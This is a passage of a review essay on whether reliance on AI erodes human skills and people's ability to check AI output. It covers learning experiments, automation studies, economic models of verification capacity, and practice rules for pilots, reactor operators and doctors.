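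Part of the remaining gap seems to come from reduced effort. Participants could skip problems, and in the first experiment those who had practised with AI skipped 20% of the test problems, compared with 11% in the other group. In all three experiments, the extra skipping was about half as large as the drop in correct answers. This doesn't prove that half the loss was due to effort, because some people may have skipped problems they would have got wrong anyway. But participants in the fraction experiments knew that their pay didn't depend on correct answers, and they had just lost access to the AI. A reward for correct answers might have closed some of the gap.

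Maier and colleagues found a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Their result is compatible with a loss as large as the one in Liu's second experiment, so the two don't necessarily conflict. If the effects do differ, it is probably because Liu's participants could get complete answers more easily. Fewer than 40% of Maier's participants ever asked for one, whereas 61% of those with AI in Liu's second experiment said they had used it mainly to get answers.

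In that same experiment, people who used the AI for answers scored 65% on the test, and people who used it for hints scored 76%. The people who asked for hints may have been better at fractions to begin with, so we can't conclude from this gap that only the answers did harm. The researchers found no clear differences on an easy test at the start, but people who had the AI and reported not using it scored 89%, while the group that never had it scored 77%. Both had practised without AI, so that difference is probably due to the kind of person who chooses not to use it.

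Shen and Tamkin's comparison of ways of using AI has the same weakness, and its groups are tiny. The four people who had the AI write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. The two who had it write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code averaged 86%.

Random assignment gives better evidence on this point. Maier and colleagues showed some participants a short note after each practice problem, describing how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. The notes roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer and raised the odds of getting a test problem right by about 50%. The result for test scores is only just significant on the planned one-sided test, and the notes may also have helped in ways other than reducing these requests. Still,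 it supports the idea that handing over the work causes the harm. Other participants, who earned fewer points if they asked for more help, used the AI less, but their test scores did not improve.

A logic-puzzle experiment found weaker effects. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 124 people who ordered six objects using five rules. During 20 minutes of practice, two of the three groups could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI reveal where one object belonged. In a final round without help, all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had been able to get help for a small fraction of a point took about 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 seconds for those who never had help. They also improved less overall, though the evidence for this is weak. People who spent more of their time working alone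 before asking for help improved more, while how often they asked seemed not to matter. Again, people chose for themselves how to work, so working alone for longer may not have caused the improvement.

These experiments show that people who hand work to an AI learn less from a short practice session. They can't show never-skilling, because a beginner who is behind after 35 minutes may catch up within a week. To show that, researchers would need to find that people still lack the skill after the training that normally teaches it.

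### When AI helps people learn

Other trials have found that AI improves learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access. The delayed test makes this result more informative than one from a single session. But another trial with a delayed test, by Barcaui and cited by Liu and colleagues, found a lasting loss among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework.

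Maier and colleagues cite one study in which students learned more from AI tutors designed around good teaching practice than from an active-learning class, and another in which AI hints in mathematics worked about as well as a human tutor's. They also describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT did better during practice but worse in the exam than students without AI, and did not realise they had learned less. A version that gave hints instead of full answers prevented the loss but did not raise exam scores above those of students without AI.

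A meta-analysis of coding studies, also cited by Maier and colleagues, found that generative AI made people more productive while they used it but had no significant effect on what they learned. So AI does not always harm learning, but we can't assume that a tutoring mode solves the problem.

Earlier worries about calculators proved mostly unfounded. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. This is a good reason not to assume the worst about AI. But students with a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, while a chatbot can make that decision for them. Margondai and colleagues offer this difference as a hypothesis about why AI might be worse for skills.

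### Longer periods of automation

Language models are too new for anyone to have studied decades of reliance on them, but some people have relied on older automation for most of their careers. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still control the plane by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. According to Margondai and colleagues, automation in aviation usually leaves manual skills largely intact but weakens cognitive ones.

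This result is worrying for anyone who hopes that people can stay good at checking AI by supervising it. Recognising a failed instrument is a form of checking, and airline pilots apparently didn't stay good at it despite supervising automation for much of their working lives. But the study tested the pilots at only one point in their careers, so it can't show how good they had once been or how much of the weakness was due to automation.

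*The Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2018) describes accountants whose firm stopped using a program that had handled its fixed-asset accounting for years. How much skill they had lost became apparent only when the program was gone and they had to recover it. We can't infer from a case study of one firm how common such losses are, but this one shows how they can go unnoticed. As long as the program worked, the accounts could look fine whether or not the accountants understood them.

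Studies that follow the same people for years are rare even for simple tools. Margondai and colleagues cite one in which people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which also declined more steeply over three years. People with a poor sense of direction may use navigation more, but that doesn't obviously explain their faster decline.

Researchers can also look for long-term effects by comparing successive groups of learners. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts of elite learners practised in a style consistent with using AI. Its tests ruled out some other explanations, such as differences in existing skill, but could not show that AI caused the change.

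### Whether people can check work they cannot produce

Losing the ability to produce something might not matter much if people could still check it. People often check work they could not have produced. Mathematicians can follow proofs they would never have found, and a pharmacist may catch a mistake in a prescription without being trained to diagnose the patient.

People may be able to catch an AI's false statements without being able to do the work themselves, but to catch its omissions they usually have to do much of the work again. If an AI system marks a harmless fold of the bowel as a polyp, the doctor can look at the marked spot and dismiss it. If the system misses a polyp, nothing on the screen shows the doctor where to look, so finding it requires inspecting the whole bowel. Similarly, a doctor who reads an AI's list of possible diagnoses can rule some out by checking them against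 the test results, but can notice that the right one is missing only by thinking of it.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Shen and Tamkin's quiz of programmers who had worked with or without AI. The gap between the two groups was largest on questions about finding errors in code and smallest on questions about understanding what code does. Shen and Tamkin suggest that both groups had read plenty of code, but the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. If so, people learn to recognise mistakes partly by making them. This was an exploratory analysis of a 14-question quiz, so it is only weak evidence that reading an AI's correct work is poor training for catching its mistakes.

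Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, argue more generally that people develop abilities by trying, failing and revising, and that studying finished work is no substitute. They point out that nobody learns to paint just by examining finished paintings. That seems right, but an art dealer who paints badly may still be very good at spotting forgeries. Dealers learn this by comparing fakes with genuine pictures and finding out when they were wrong. People who never write code might likewise learn to check it by looking for errors in many programs and being told which ones they missed.

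Whether someone could once do the work also seems to matter, though none of the studies here tests this. A programmer with 20 years' experience who now only reviews AI-written code has already made and fixed thousands of mistakes, and may remain a good checker for a long time. A beginner who starts out as a reviewer lacks that experience.

Hardly any of these studies measure how well people find errors in an AI system's output. The endoscopists looked for polyps and the students solved fractions, all without AI. Dratsch and colleagues did test how radiologists responded to wrong suggestions, but not whether their responses changed as they got used to the tool. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. By the third survey, almost all of them used AI daily, and they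 had become less confident that they could prove its answers to harder problems correct. But the study had only 21 to 36 participants in each round and no comparison group. Lower confidence may also be a good sign, if people had overestimated their ability to check.

A better study would take people who can already do a job and randomly assign them to do it without AI, review an AI's work, or do some of each. Every few months, all of them would review AI output in which the researchers had planted errors. A similar study of beginners could show whether people can learn to check work without first learning to do it.

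The test would not have to be very large. Suppose one group catches 80% of the seeded errors and another catches 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 290 seeded errors per group, or roughly ten for each of 30 people. They would need somewhat more in practice, because a person who misses one error is more likely to miss others. Getting each group to follow its assigned conditions for years would be much harder. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway during a single session.

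## Why better automated checks can leave weaker human checkers

Nobody has run a years-long experiment on people who mostly check an AI's work, but engineers have worried about the same problem for decades. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how designers of factories and aircraft automated whatever they could, then left people to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. But doing the routine work had kept people able to take over. An experienced operator who has only monitored a process for years may have lost the skill to run it, and will have to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

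Knowledge fades, just as manual skill does, because people recall best what they use often. People also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on their skills", meaning the skills of monitors who had once run the process by hand. Later operators would not have that experience.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. A recent economic model shows why an organisation might not pay for that training even if it understood the need.

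### Why a better checker makes skill worth less

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, imagine an organisation that has to find a certain kind of error, such as a security flaw in software. It has human reviewers and an automated checker, which sometimes stops working. Their illustration makes three main assumptions:

- Reviewers lose 15% of their skill each period unless practice or training replaces it.
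- Practice costs output, because people do by hand what the automated system would do faster. Training costs money too.
- Reviewers and the checker supply separate evidence, so human skill helps even while the checker is working.

The organisation foresees all of this and bears the full harm from every error it misses. It chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total expected cost, so nobody in the model is careless or short-sighted.

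A better automated checker leaves fewer errors for people to catch, which makes extra human skill less valuable. By Gan and Gan's formula, doubling the skill of low-skilled reviewers raises the share of errors caught from 59% to 68% if they work with the weakest checker in the illustration, but only from 99.4% to 99.6% if they work with the best. The extra skill would help far more during a checker failure, when it would raise that share from 30% to 44%. But the checker works 80% of the time, so the organisation with the best checker gains little from spending on skill in most periods, and it cuts back.

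The results after a long spell without failures are:

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People with no training in the task would catch about 13% of errors, so reviewers who rely on the best checker are not much better than beginners when it fails. They recover fairly quickly because, in this illustration, new training helps after a single period.

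These figures come from a model with invented parameters, so they show only that a sensible organisation could end up in this position. They don't show that it chose badly. The organisation with the best automated checker misses more errors during failures than the one with the weakest (41.3% against 23.0%), but fewer over the long run (8.8% against 15.0%). When both start with the same skill, its expected cost, including the harm from missed errors, is about 62% lower.

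The organisation could have both the better checker and skilled reviewers. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of always keeping enough skill to catch half of the errors without the checker. With the best checker, this adds about 15% to the organisation's costs. The total is still less than half of what it would be with the weakest checker. The model therefore gives little reason to refuse better tools, but it does support setting a minimum level of unaided performance, because an organisation that looks only at expected cost won't accept the extra 15%.

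The result also depends on the automated checker being a substitute for human checkers. If a tool marks suspicious lines of code but a programmer must still work out whether each one is a real flaw, improving the tool might make the programmer's skill more valuable. An AI system that only labels the code safe is closer to the checker in the model.

### Measuring verification capacity

Gan and Gan's measure of skill comes from signal detection theory, a standard account of how well people tell two kinds of thing apart. Faulty work tends to look more suspicious than sound work, but some sound work looks more suspicious than some faulty work. A reviewer rejects anything that looks suspicious enough. A stricter reviewer catches more errors but also raises more false alarms by rejecting sound work. The share of errors caught is a bad measure of skill on its own, because a reviewer who rejects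 everything catches every error.

The usual measure, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", uses both rates:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work rejected)

Here z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and rejects 5% of sound work has a d′ of about 2.5. One who catches 90% of errors but rejects 40% of sound work has a d′ of about 1.5, and so is worse at telling flawed work from sound work despite catching more errors.

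When two sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their d′ scores add up. An organisation can therefore separate the reviewers' contribution from the tool's by testing the same reviewers with and without it. With 5% false alarms, reviewers catch 91.1% of errors using the middle checker in the table and 50% without it. Their d′ is about 2.99 with the tool and 1.64 without, which gives squares of 8.96 and 2.71. The difference, 6.25, is the tool's contribution. Of the reviewers' 2.71, untrained people could supply 0.25, and the other 2.46 is acquired skill. To catch 90% of errors unaided at the same false-alarm rate, the reviewers would need 8.31 of acquired skill, more than three times what they have.

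The tests need new cases whose correct answers someone has established independently. Where real errors are too rare, testers can plant errors in work that others have verified, though the results apply only to the kinds of error they planted.

Testing the tool alone on the same cases is also useful. If its squared score is 6.25 but it adds only 4 to the reviewers' squared score, then either its evidence overlaps with theirs or they are using it badly, perhaps because of automation bias. Repeating the test on current work can also reveal that the tool has stopped detecting some errors.

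### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation may plan to retrain its reviewers if the automated checker ever fails, but that plan gives no protection until the training starts to help.

Suppose reviewers need a skill level of 1 to catch enough errors without the checker. They lose a tenth of their skill each period, and new training first helps four periods after the checker fails. If their skill is 1 when the checker fails, it falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three periods, before the training helps. To still have a skill of 1 in the last of those periods, they must start at 1 ÷ 0.729, or about 1.37. In general, if a share s of skill survives each period and training takes L periods to help, the starting level must be the required level divided by s^(L−1).

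The required reserve grows quickly with the time it takes to learn a skill. If training took 12 periods to help, the reviewers would have to start at a level of about 3.2. People already in training reduce this requirement. If trainees who started earlier add 0.1 each period, a starting level of 1 is enough, because each period's gain replaces the loss. A steady supply of trainees can therefore substitute for a large reserve, so it is risky to cut both at once.

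This calculation doesn't depend on whether AI caused any loss of skill, or on how the organisation makes its decisions. It does assume that people checking by hand during the failure don't learn from it quickly enough to help. If they do, they can start with less skill.

### Who pays for skill

The organisation in the table bears all the harm from its missed errors. A real software company may bear only part of the harm from a security flaw, because its customers suffer the rest. Gan and Gan find that with the middle checker, an organisation bearing 30% of the harm keeps a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46. When the checker first fails, that organisation catches 23% of errors instead of 50%. An organisation bearing less than about 3.4% of the harm would never invest in skill.

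Making companies liable for the harm would help, but that is hard when the harm appears years later. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give the example of AI-written code that passes every test but contains a hidden vulnerability. The company gains as soon as it uses the code, and if the flaw causes damage later, much of the loss may fall on others.

Employers also hesitate to pay for skills that workers can take elsewhere. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that firms in a competitive market would pay nothing towards fully portable training, because they would have to raise trained workers' wages to keep them. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) show in *Managing the Human Fallback* that this reluctance could partly reverse if workers care a lot about what they will learn, because firms may then compete for them by offering jobs that build skill. But in their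 model, this competition favours workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, whereas firms whose workers can't leave put the most effort into the least skilled, who have the most to learn. A competitive labour market might therefore preserve the skills of people near the top while doing less for beginners.

Cutting junior posts is tempting because the savings come at once and the losses much later. Suppose a hospital needs ten years to turn a new pharmacist into one who can spot an AI system's rare mistakes. If it hires no new pharmacists from 2027 to 2031, it saves five years of salaries, and its existing experts still catch errors. But from 2037 to 2041 it gets no new experts, and by then it is too late to train them. It could hire some from other hospitals, unless they had all stopped hiring new pharmacists too. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, calls this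 "capability debt" and argues that managers overlook it because the visible output doesn't drop.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) points out that a shortage of experts would also make each check more expensive. Organisations would then stop checking some claims they check today.

Catalini and colleagues put the loss of junior work into an equation:

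growth of expertise = δ × study^γ × practice^(1−γ) − d × expertise

Here δ is the rate of learning, d is the rate at which expertise fades, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the importance of study relative to practice. Because the equation multiplies study by practice, more of one can't fully replace the other. If they matter equally, cutting practice by three quarters halves the new expertise that the same amount of study produces. With no practice, study produces no new expertise. That seems too strong, since someone who has only read about drug interactions still knows something about them. Practice in this equation includes simulated cases, weighted by how realistic they are, so good simulations could make up for lost junior work.

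When employers won't pay for training, juniors have difficulty paying for it themselves, because they have little money and lenders can't repossess a skill if the borrower fails to repay (Ide 2025, *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*). They instead do routine work for experts in exchange for training, and automation makes that work less valuable. In Ide's model, automating this work raises output immediately but can slow later growth, even if the number of junior jobs stays the same, because fewer juniors learn from the best experts. AI can also have the opposite effect if it saves experts enough supervision time for each to take on more juniors.

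Some evidence suggests that employers are hiring fewer juniors. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used US payroll data to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. In June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers seemed to come mainly from reduced hiring.

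Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that they can't say how much of the gap AI caused. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. Employment figures also don't measure how much the remaining juniors are learning. Still, if firms were saving money by developing fewer future experts, we would expect a gap among young workers but not experienced ones.

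### When letting skills go is sensible

One objection to keeping a reserve of human skill is that a good automated checker may hardly ever fail. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, which would be terrible for most commercial services. If failures were much rarer, an organisation that cared only about average cost would keep even less skill, and would often be right to.

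The objection is weaker when the checker tends to fail at times when errors are more common. A major change to software might introduce new flaws and also make the software impossible for the checker to analyse. An attacker could wait for an outage, when the organisation with the best checker misses 78.5% of errors, compared with its average of 8.8%. If the checker fails silently, the organisation won't know that it needs its reserve.

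The model also leaves out the skill people need to judge how good the automated checker is. That skill is valuable even if the checker never fails. But people can judge the checker by reviewing random samples of its work, so this is a reason to keep a few skilled people rather than to keep every reviewer in practice.

A second automated checker might be cheaper than a human reserve, and Gan and Gan accept that it could make the reserve unnecessary. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 AI-written pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7%. But that was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, which may have been a better reviewer.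 The mixed pair still missed more than 40% of the errors.

How much a second checker helps depends on how often both make the same mistake. If each accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept the same false claim in a share p² + ρp(1 − p) of cases. If p is 10% and their errors are independent, that share is 1%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the correlation between models' errors, using one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal states. The average was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those levels, two checkers that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept about 4.2% of them if they came from the same family and 3.3% if they came from different families.

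In the tests, pairing models from different families made almost no difference. By one method, same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims and different-family pairs 8.9%. By another, different-family pairs did slightly worse. Each model's accuracy also mattered, and it varied widely.

Organisations can find some shared errors without experts by looking for contradictions. If two models both accept that x is greater than y and that x is less than y, both must be wrong about something. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and don't reveal the mistake. A second checker from another company is therefore good protection against an outage at the first, but much weaker protection against errors they share.

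Some work can stop until the checker is back. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, which it isn't for an aircraft in flight. The Utah acne pilot could probably pause for a week without much harm, but an emergency ward could not. An organisation can also keep working more slowly by having reviewers reject more work. In Gan and Gan's illustration, when the best checker first fails, reviewers who have relied on it catch 21.5% of errors if they reject 5% of sound work, and 50.6% if they reject 20%. This is a good option for short outages that people notice, but much less useful if the checker is gone for good and new reviewers need years of training.

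Trying to keep every old skill would also be wasteful, and tradition alone doesn't justify the errors that practice can cause. If a junior doctor is right about drug interactions 70% of the time and an AI system is right 95% of the time, every 100 cases she decides alone for practice will lead to about 25 extra wrong decisions, unless someone compares her answers with the AI's before acting on them.

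*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, suggests how to decide which skills to keep. Overseeing an AI takes little skill where an easy, limited check exists, but full competence in the subject where none does. For example, nobody needs to stay good at checking the steps of a Lean proof by hand, but some people must be able to read its formal statement. The skills most worth keeping are those that catch serious errors no other check would catch in time, especially if the skills would take years to rebuild. That probably excludes most of the skills AI is replacing.

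### Data that would test the model

The model predicts that people will practise less once they have a better automated checker, and that their unaided performance will then fall. A before-and-after comparison, like the Polish colonoscopy study, can't show whether less practice caused a fall. Gan and Gan propose giving a checking tool to teams in a random order, to compare teams that have it with teams still waiting. They would record how much each team practised and regularly test everyone without the tool. They would also give extra training to randomly chosen teams, to see whether it prevented any decline.

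Several results would count against the model or make it less worrying. If teams practised less but did just as well unaided, their skill would be fading more slowly than the model assumes. If a little training kept their skill up, an organisation could rely on the automated checker and still keep a reserve of skilled people. And if reviewers' skill made the tool more useful, better tools might give organisations a reason to invest in that skill.

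The tests would have to be fairly large. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, one person's squared d′ has a standard error of about 0.8. A reviewer with the middle checker's skill of 2.46 would lose 0.37 in one period without practice. Researchers would have to test roughly 75 people before and after that period to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. Over five periods the loss would be about 1.4, and testing about six people might be enough, though differences between people would increase both sample sizes.

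Organisations could collect some of the missing figures without an experiment. They could record how often reviewers work without the tool, retest them after different intervals, and note how long new recruits take to become competent. An organisation could then use those figures to calculate its own reserve, instead of using the made-up figure of a tenth of skill lost per period.

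## Keeping practitioners able to work and check without AI

Reactor operators and airline pilots spend much of their time supervising automatic systems but have to take over when something fails. US law requires both to keep in practice. These rules are probably the best existing model for doctors or programmers who work with AI, though the rules have gaps that new ones should avoid.

### Practice rules for reactor operators

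The *Licenses* subpart of the Code of Federal Regulations requires power reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under a licensed operator's direction before returning to the job.

Operators also have to pass an operating test every year, and a written exam as part of a retraining programme that restarts at least every two years. Under the standard programme, they must practise some events every year, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years, including a failure of the nuclear instruments and a malfunction of an automatic control system. They can use a simulator for anything they don't do at the plant. A plant may replace this list with its own programme if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves, but its operators must still pass the annual test. The Commission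 can run the tests itself instead of accepting the company's word that its operators passed.

For work with AI, the test and the rehearsed failures are more useful models than the minimum number of shifts. A radiologist could meet a similar minimum while using the AI every day, and nobody would learn how well she reads scans without it. But a reactor's possible failures are easier to list than an AI system's mistakes, which can change with every new version, so a hospital that copied the nuclear rules would have to keep updating its list of mistakes to rehearse.

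### Practice rules for pilots

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* rule requires airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days, either in the type of aircraft they fly or in an approved simulator. A pilot who falls short has to make three more under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The rule doesn't mention the autopilot, so a pilot can satisfy it while flying by hand for only a few minutes at a time.

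In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued *Manual Flight Operations* in response to an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines, but did not require them, to give pilots chances to fly by hand, both in training and on ordinary flights.

Three years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA couldn't tell how often pilots flew manually, or whether its advice had changed anything. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. The auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines. Only two analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of the two that discouraged it restricted manual flying mainly to "low-threat" environments, though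 its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew in such environments.

Tests didn't reliably fill the gap. A pilot who evaluated others on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most of those pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid making mistakes. The auditors also cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots. Although 80% of them said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, the group's average scores on manual manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, where 4 met the FAA's standard. The study can't show that these pilots had once been better, but it is a good reason not to rely on professionals' own reports that they are keeping up their skills.

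The binding rules are now stricter. Pilots must practise several kinds of manual flying, including departures and arrivals, in a simulator every 24 months under the *Pilots* section on extended envelope training in the Code of Federal Regulations. Airlines had until 2019 to comply.

Manual flying on ordinary flights is still largely up to the airline. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, but advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. That suggests practice matters, although better pilots might also fly more. It doesn't show how many hours are enough,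 so the FAA seems right to be wary of quotas. Still, an airline can measure manual flying without setting a quota, and two of the nine airlines in the audit already had the data to do so.

Practice on real flights can also do harm. EASA, the European regulator, is more cautious than the FAA about extensive manual flying with passengers on board (*Manual Flight Training and Operations*, 2025). It recommends that airlines use flight data to see whether manual flying makes flights less precise, and adjust their policies to balance the benefits against the drawbacks. Some European airlines require full automation except for takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

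### Working some cases without AI

Similar worries exist in hospitals. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, as saying, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment.

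One proposal is for doctors, especially trainees, to handle some cases without AI. They would then practise the whole task, including looking for things an AI might miss. Where the AI is more accurate than the doctor, this leads to some extra wrong decisions. Practising on past cases with known outcomes avoids those errors, though it takes time. Gan and Gan cite research in which simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training. They caution that simulated cases may not cover the range that doctors meet in ordinary work.

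Requiring doctors to do some cases without AI may not preserve their skill. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI after the system arrived, but their detection rate in those examinations fell. If AI caused the fall, too little unaided practice was probably not the main reason, and such a requirement would not have prevented it. The requirement looks more useful for trainees, who still have to acquire the skill.

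### Answering before the AI does

Doctors could also record their own answer before they see the AI's. OnlineMedEd, a medical education company, recommends that trainees write down their own list of possible diagnoses before consulting AI, and that teachers grade their reasoning as well as the final answer. Answering first gives doctors practice in coming up with diagnoses, a skill they need to notice what an AI's list leaves out, and keeps their opinion independent of the AI's.

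Unlike working alone, this need not lead to extra wrong decisions, because the doctor sees the AI's answer before acting. But spending three minutes on each of 20 cases takes an hour a day, so a hospital might require it only for a random sample. It would also be unsuitable for emergencies in which minutes matter.

There is little evidence that having doctors write down their own answer before seeing the AI's preserves their skill. OnlineMedEd refers to early evidence, but for structured approaches in general. In a logic-puzzle experiment, people who worked alone for longer before asking for help improved more, but they chose how long to wait, so the wait may not have caused the improvement. Some doctors would probably write down the first thing that came to mind, knowing the AI's answer was about to appear.

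Still, the recorded answers would be useful for detecting a fall in accuracy. Suppose 20 junior doctors each record ten answers a week, and the hospital later establishes the correct diagnoses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65%, the hospital would need about 1,370 answers from before the fall and as many from after it. Collecting each set would take about seven weeks, or somewhat longer because answers from the same doctor tend to be similar. If it detected a fall, the hospital would then have to find out whether the doctors had lost skill or were just making less effort.

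### Planting errors for reviewers to find

The skill of catching an AI's mistakes becomes harder to maintain as those mistakes become rarer. Adding deliberate errors to the cases people review, known as seeding, lets them practice this skill and measures how well they do. If an AI is wrong in one case out of 200, a reviewer who reads 50 cases a day sees a real error about every four days, and may never hear about the ones she misses. One seeded error a day would give her about 20 more a month, with immediate feedback on each, for about 2% more reading. If a department's ten reviewers caught 70% of the seeded errors, it could estimate its catch rate to within about six percentage points each month.

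The main danger of planting errors is that someone will act on one. The software should reveal each planted error as soon as the reviewer has signed off, before the result reaches anyone else. The errors must also resemble the AI's real ones, or reviewers may get good at spotting only planted ones. A hospital could draw them from mistakes discovered later, such as cancers that the AI missed. It would need to update the collection whenever the AI changed.

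Some evidence from aviation supports this kind of test. According to the inspector general's audit, FAA inspectors didn't know how to assess how well pilots were monitoring the aircraft, other than by listening for the remarks pilots are supposed to make aloud. Industry experts suggested measuring whether pilots notice changes to the autopilot's settings or departures from the flight path.

The tests would have to be unpredictable. The FAA's 2022 guidance warns that many manual flying exercises are so well known that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. A NASA study described in the audit compared how pilots responded to abnormal events when these were predictable, as is common in training, and when they were less predictable. It found that what pilots learn in training may not carry over well to real flights.

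Seeded errors are more clearly useful for measuring the skill than for maintaining it. Virginia Tech Carilion's *The Real Risk*, a medical school's guide to automation bias, says that generic warnings don't prevent the bias and that trainees should practise questioning AI outputs. That seems sensible, but Gan and Gan cite a review that found neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, even among experts. Frequently showing practitioners which errors they missed might work better, though somebody would need to test this over several years.

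### Rotating people through review posts

An organisation can also move people between producing work and reviewing it. Someone who only reviews an AI's code may stop running into the kinds of mistake that programmers learn from, and someone who only produces code with an AI may never learn to review it thoroughly. Rotation spreads both skills, so the organisation doesn't depend on a few permanent reviewers. New reviewers miss more at first, so the organisation could borrow from the nuclear rule and have them work under supervision before they take over.

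Hardly any direct evidence exists on whether rotation protects against AI's effects. However, Gan and Gan's data show that one kind of checker can be in short supply even when another is not. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose by 59.8%. The number of reviewers more than doubled after the conference introduced a reviewing requirement. But the number of area chairs, who weigh conflicting reviews and help reach decisions, rose by only 31.9%, so their average load grew from 11.6 submissions to 14.1. An organisation that rotates people only through the easiest review post may likewise have nobody who can settle difficult cases.

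### Stating what a deployment will displace

Before introducing an AI system, an organisation could publish a statement of the human skills it expects the system to displace. A hospital pharmacy's statement might say that the AI will take over the first check for drug interactions from trainees. It would explain how trainees will learn to recognise a dangerous combination, who will do the checks if the system fails, and when the hospital will next test them. Some hospitals already do part of this. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, a US hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees.

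A statement makes a future loss of skill visible while the organisation can still plan for it, and gives outsiders something to compare with later test results. It doesn't preserve skill by itself. Writing one takes staff time, and without those tests it could easily become a form that nobody reads.

An earlier study described by Gan and Gan suggests that such statements are feasible. It sorted 19,265 descriptions of work tasks by whether they involved producing something or judging whether it was correct and fit for use. Different AI models sorted them in much the same way. But these categories don't show how well anyone does the work. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations adapt them to record which tasks people still perform, what feedback they get, and which practice their training replaces. There seems to be no evidence yet on whether organisations that write such statements preserve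 more skill.

### What EU law requires of overseers

Gan and Gan describe two rules in the European Union's AI Act on human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by staying aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

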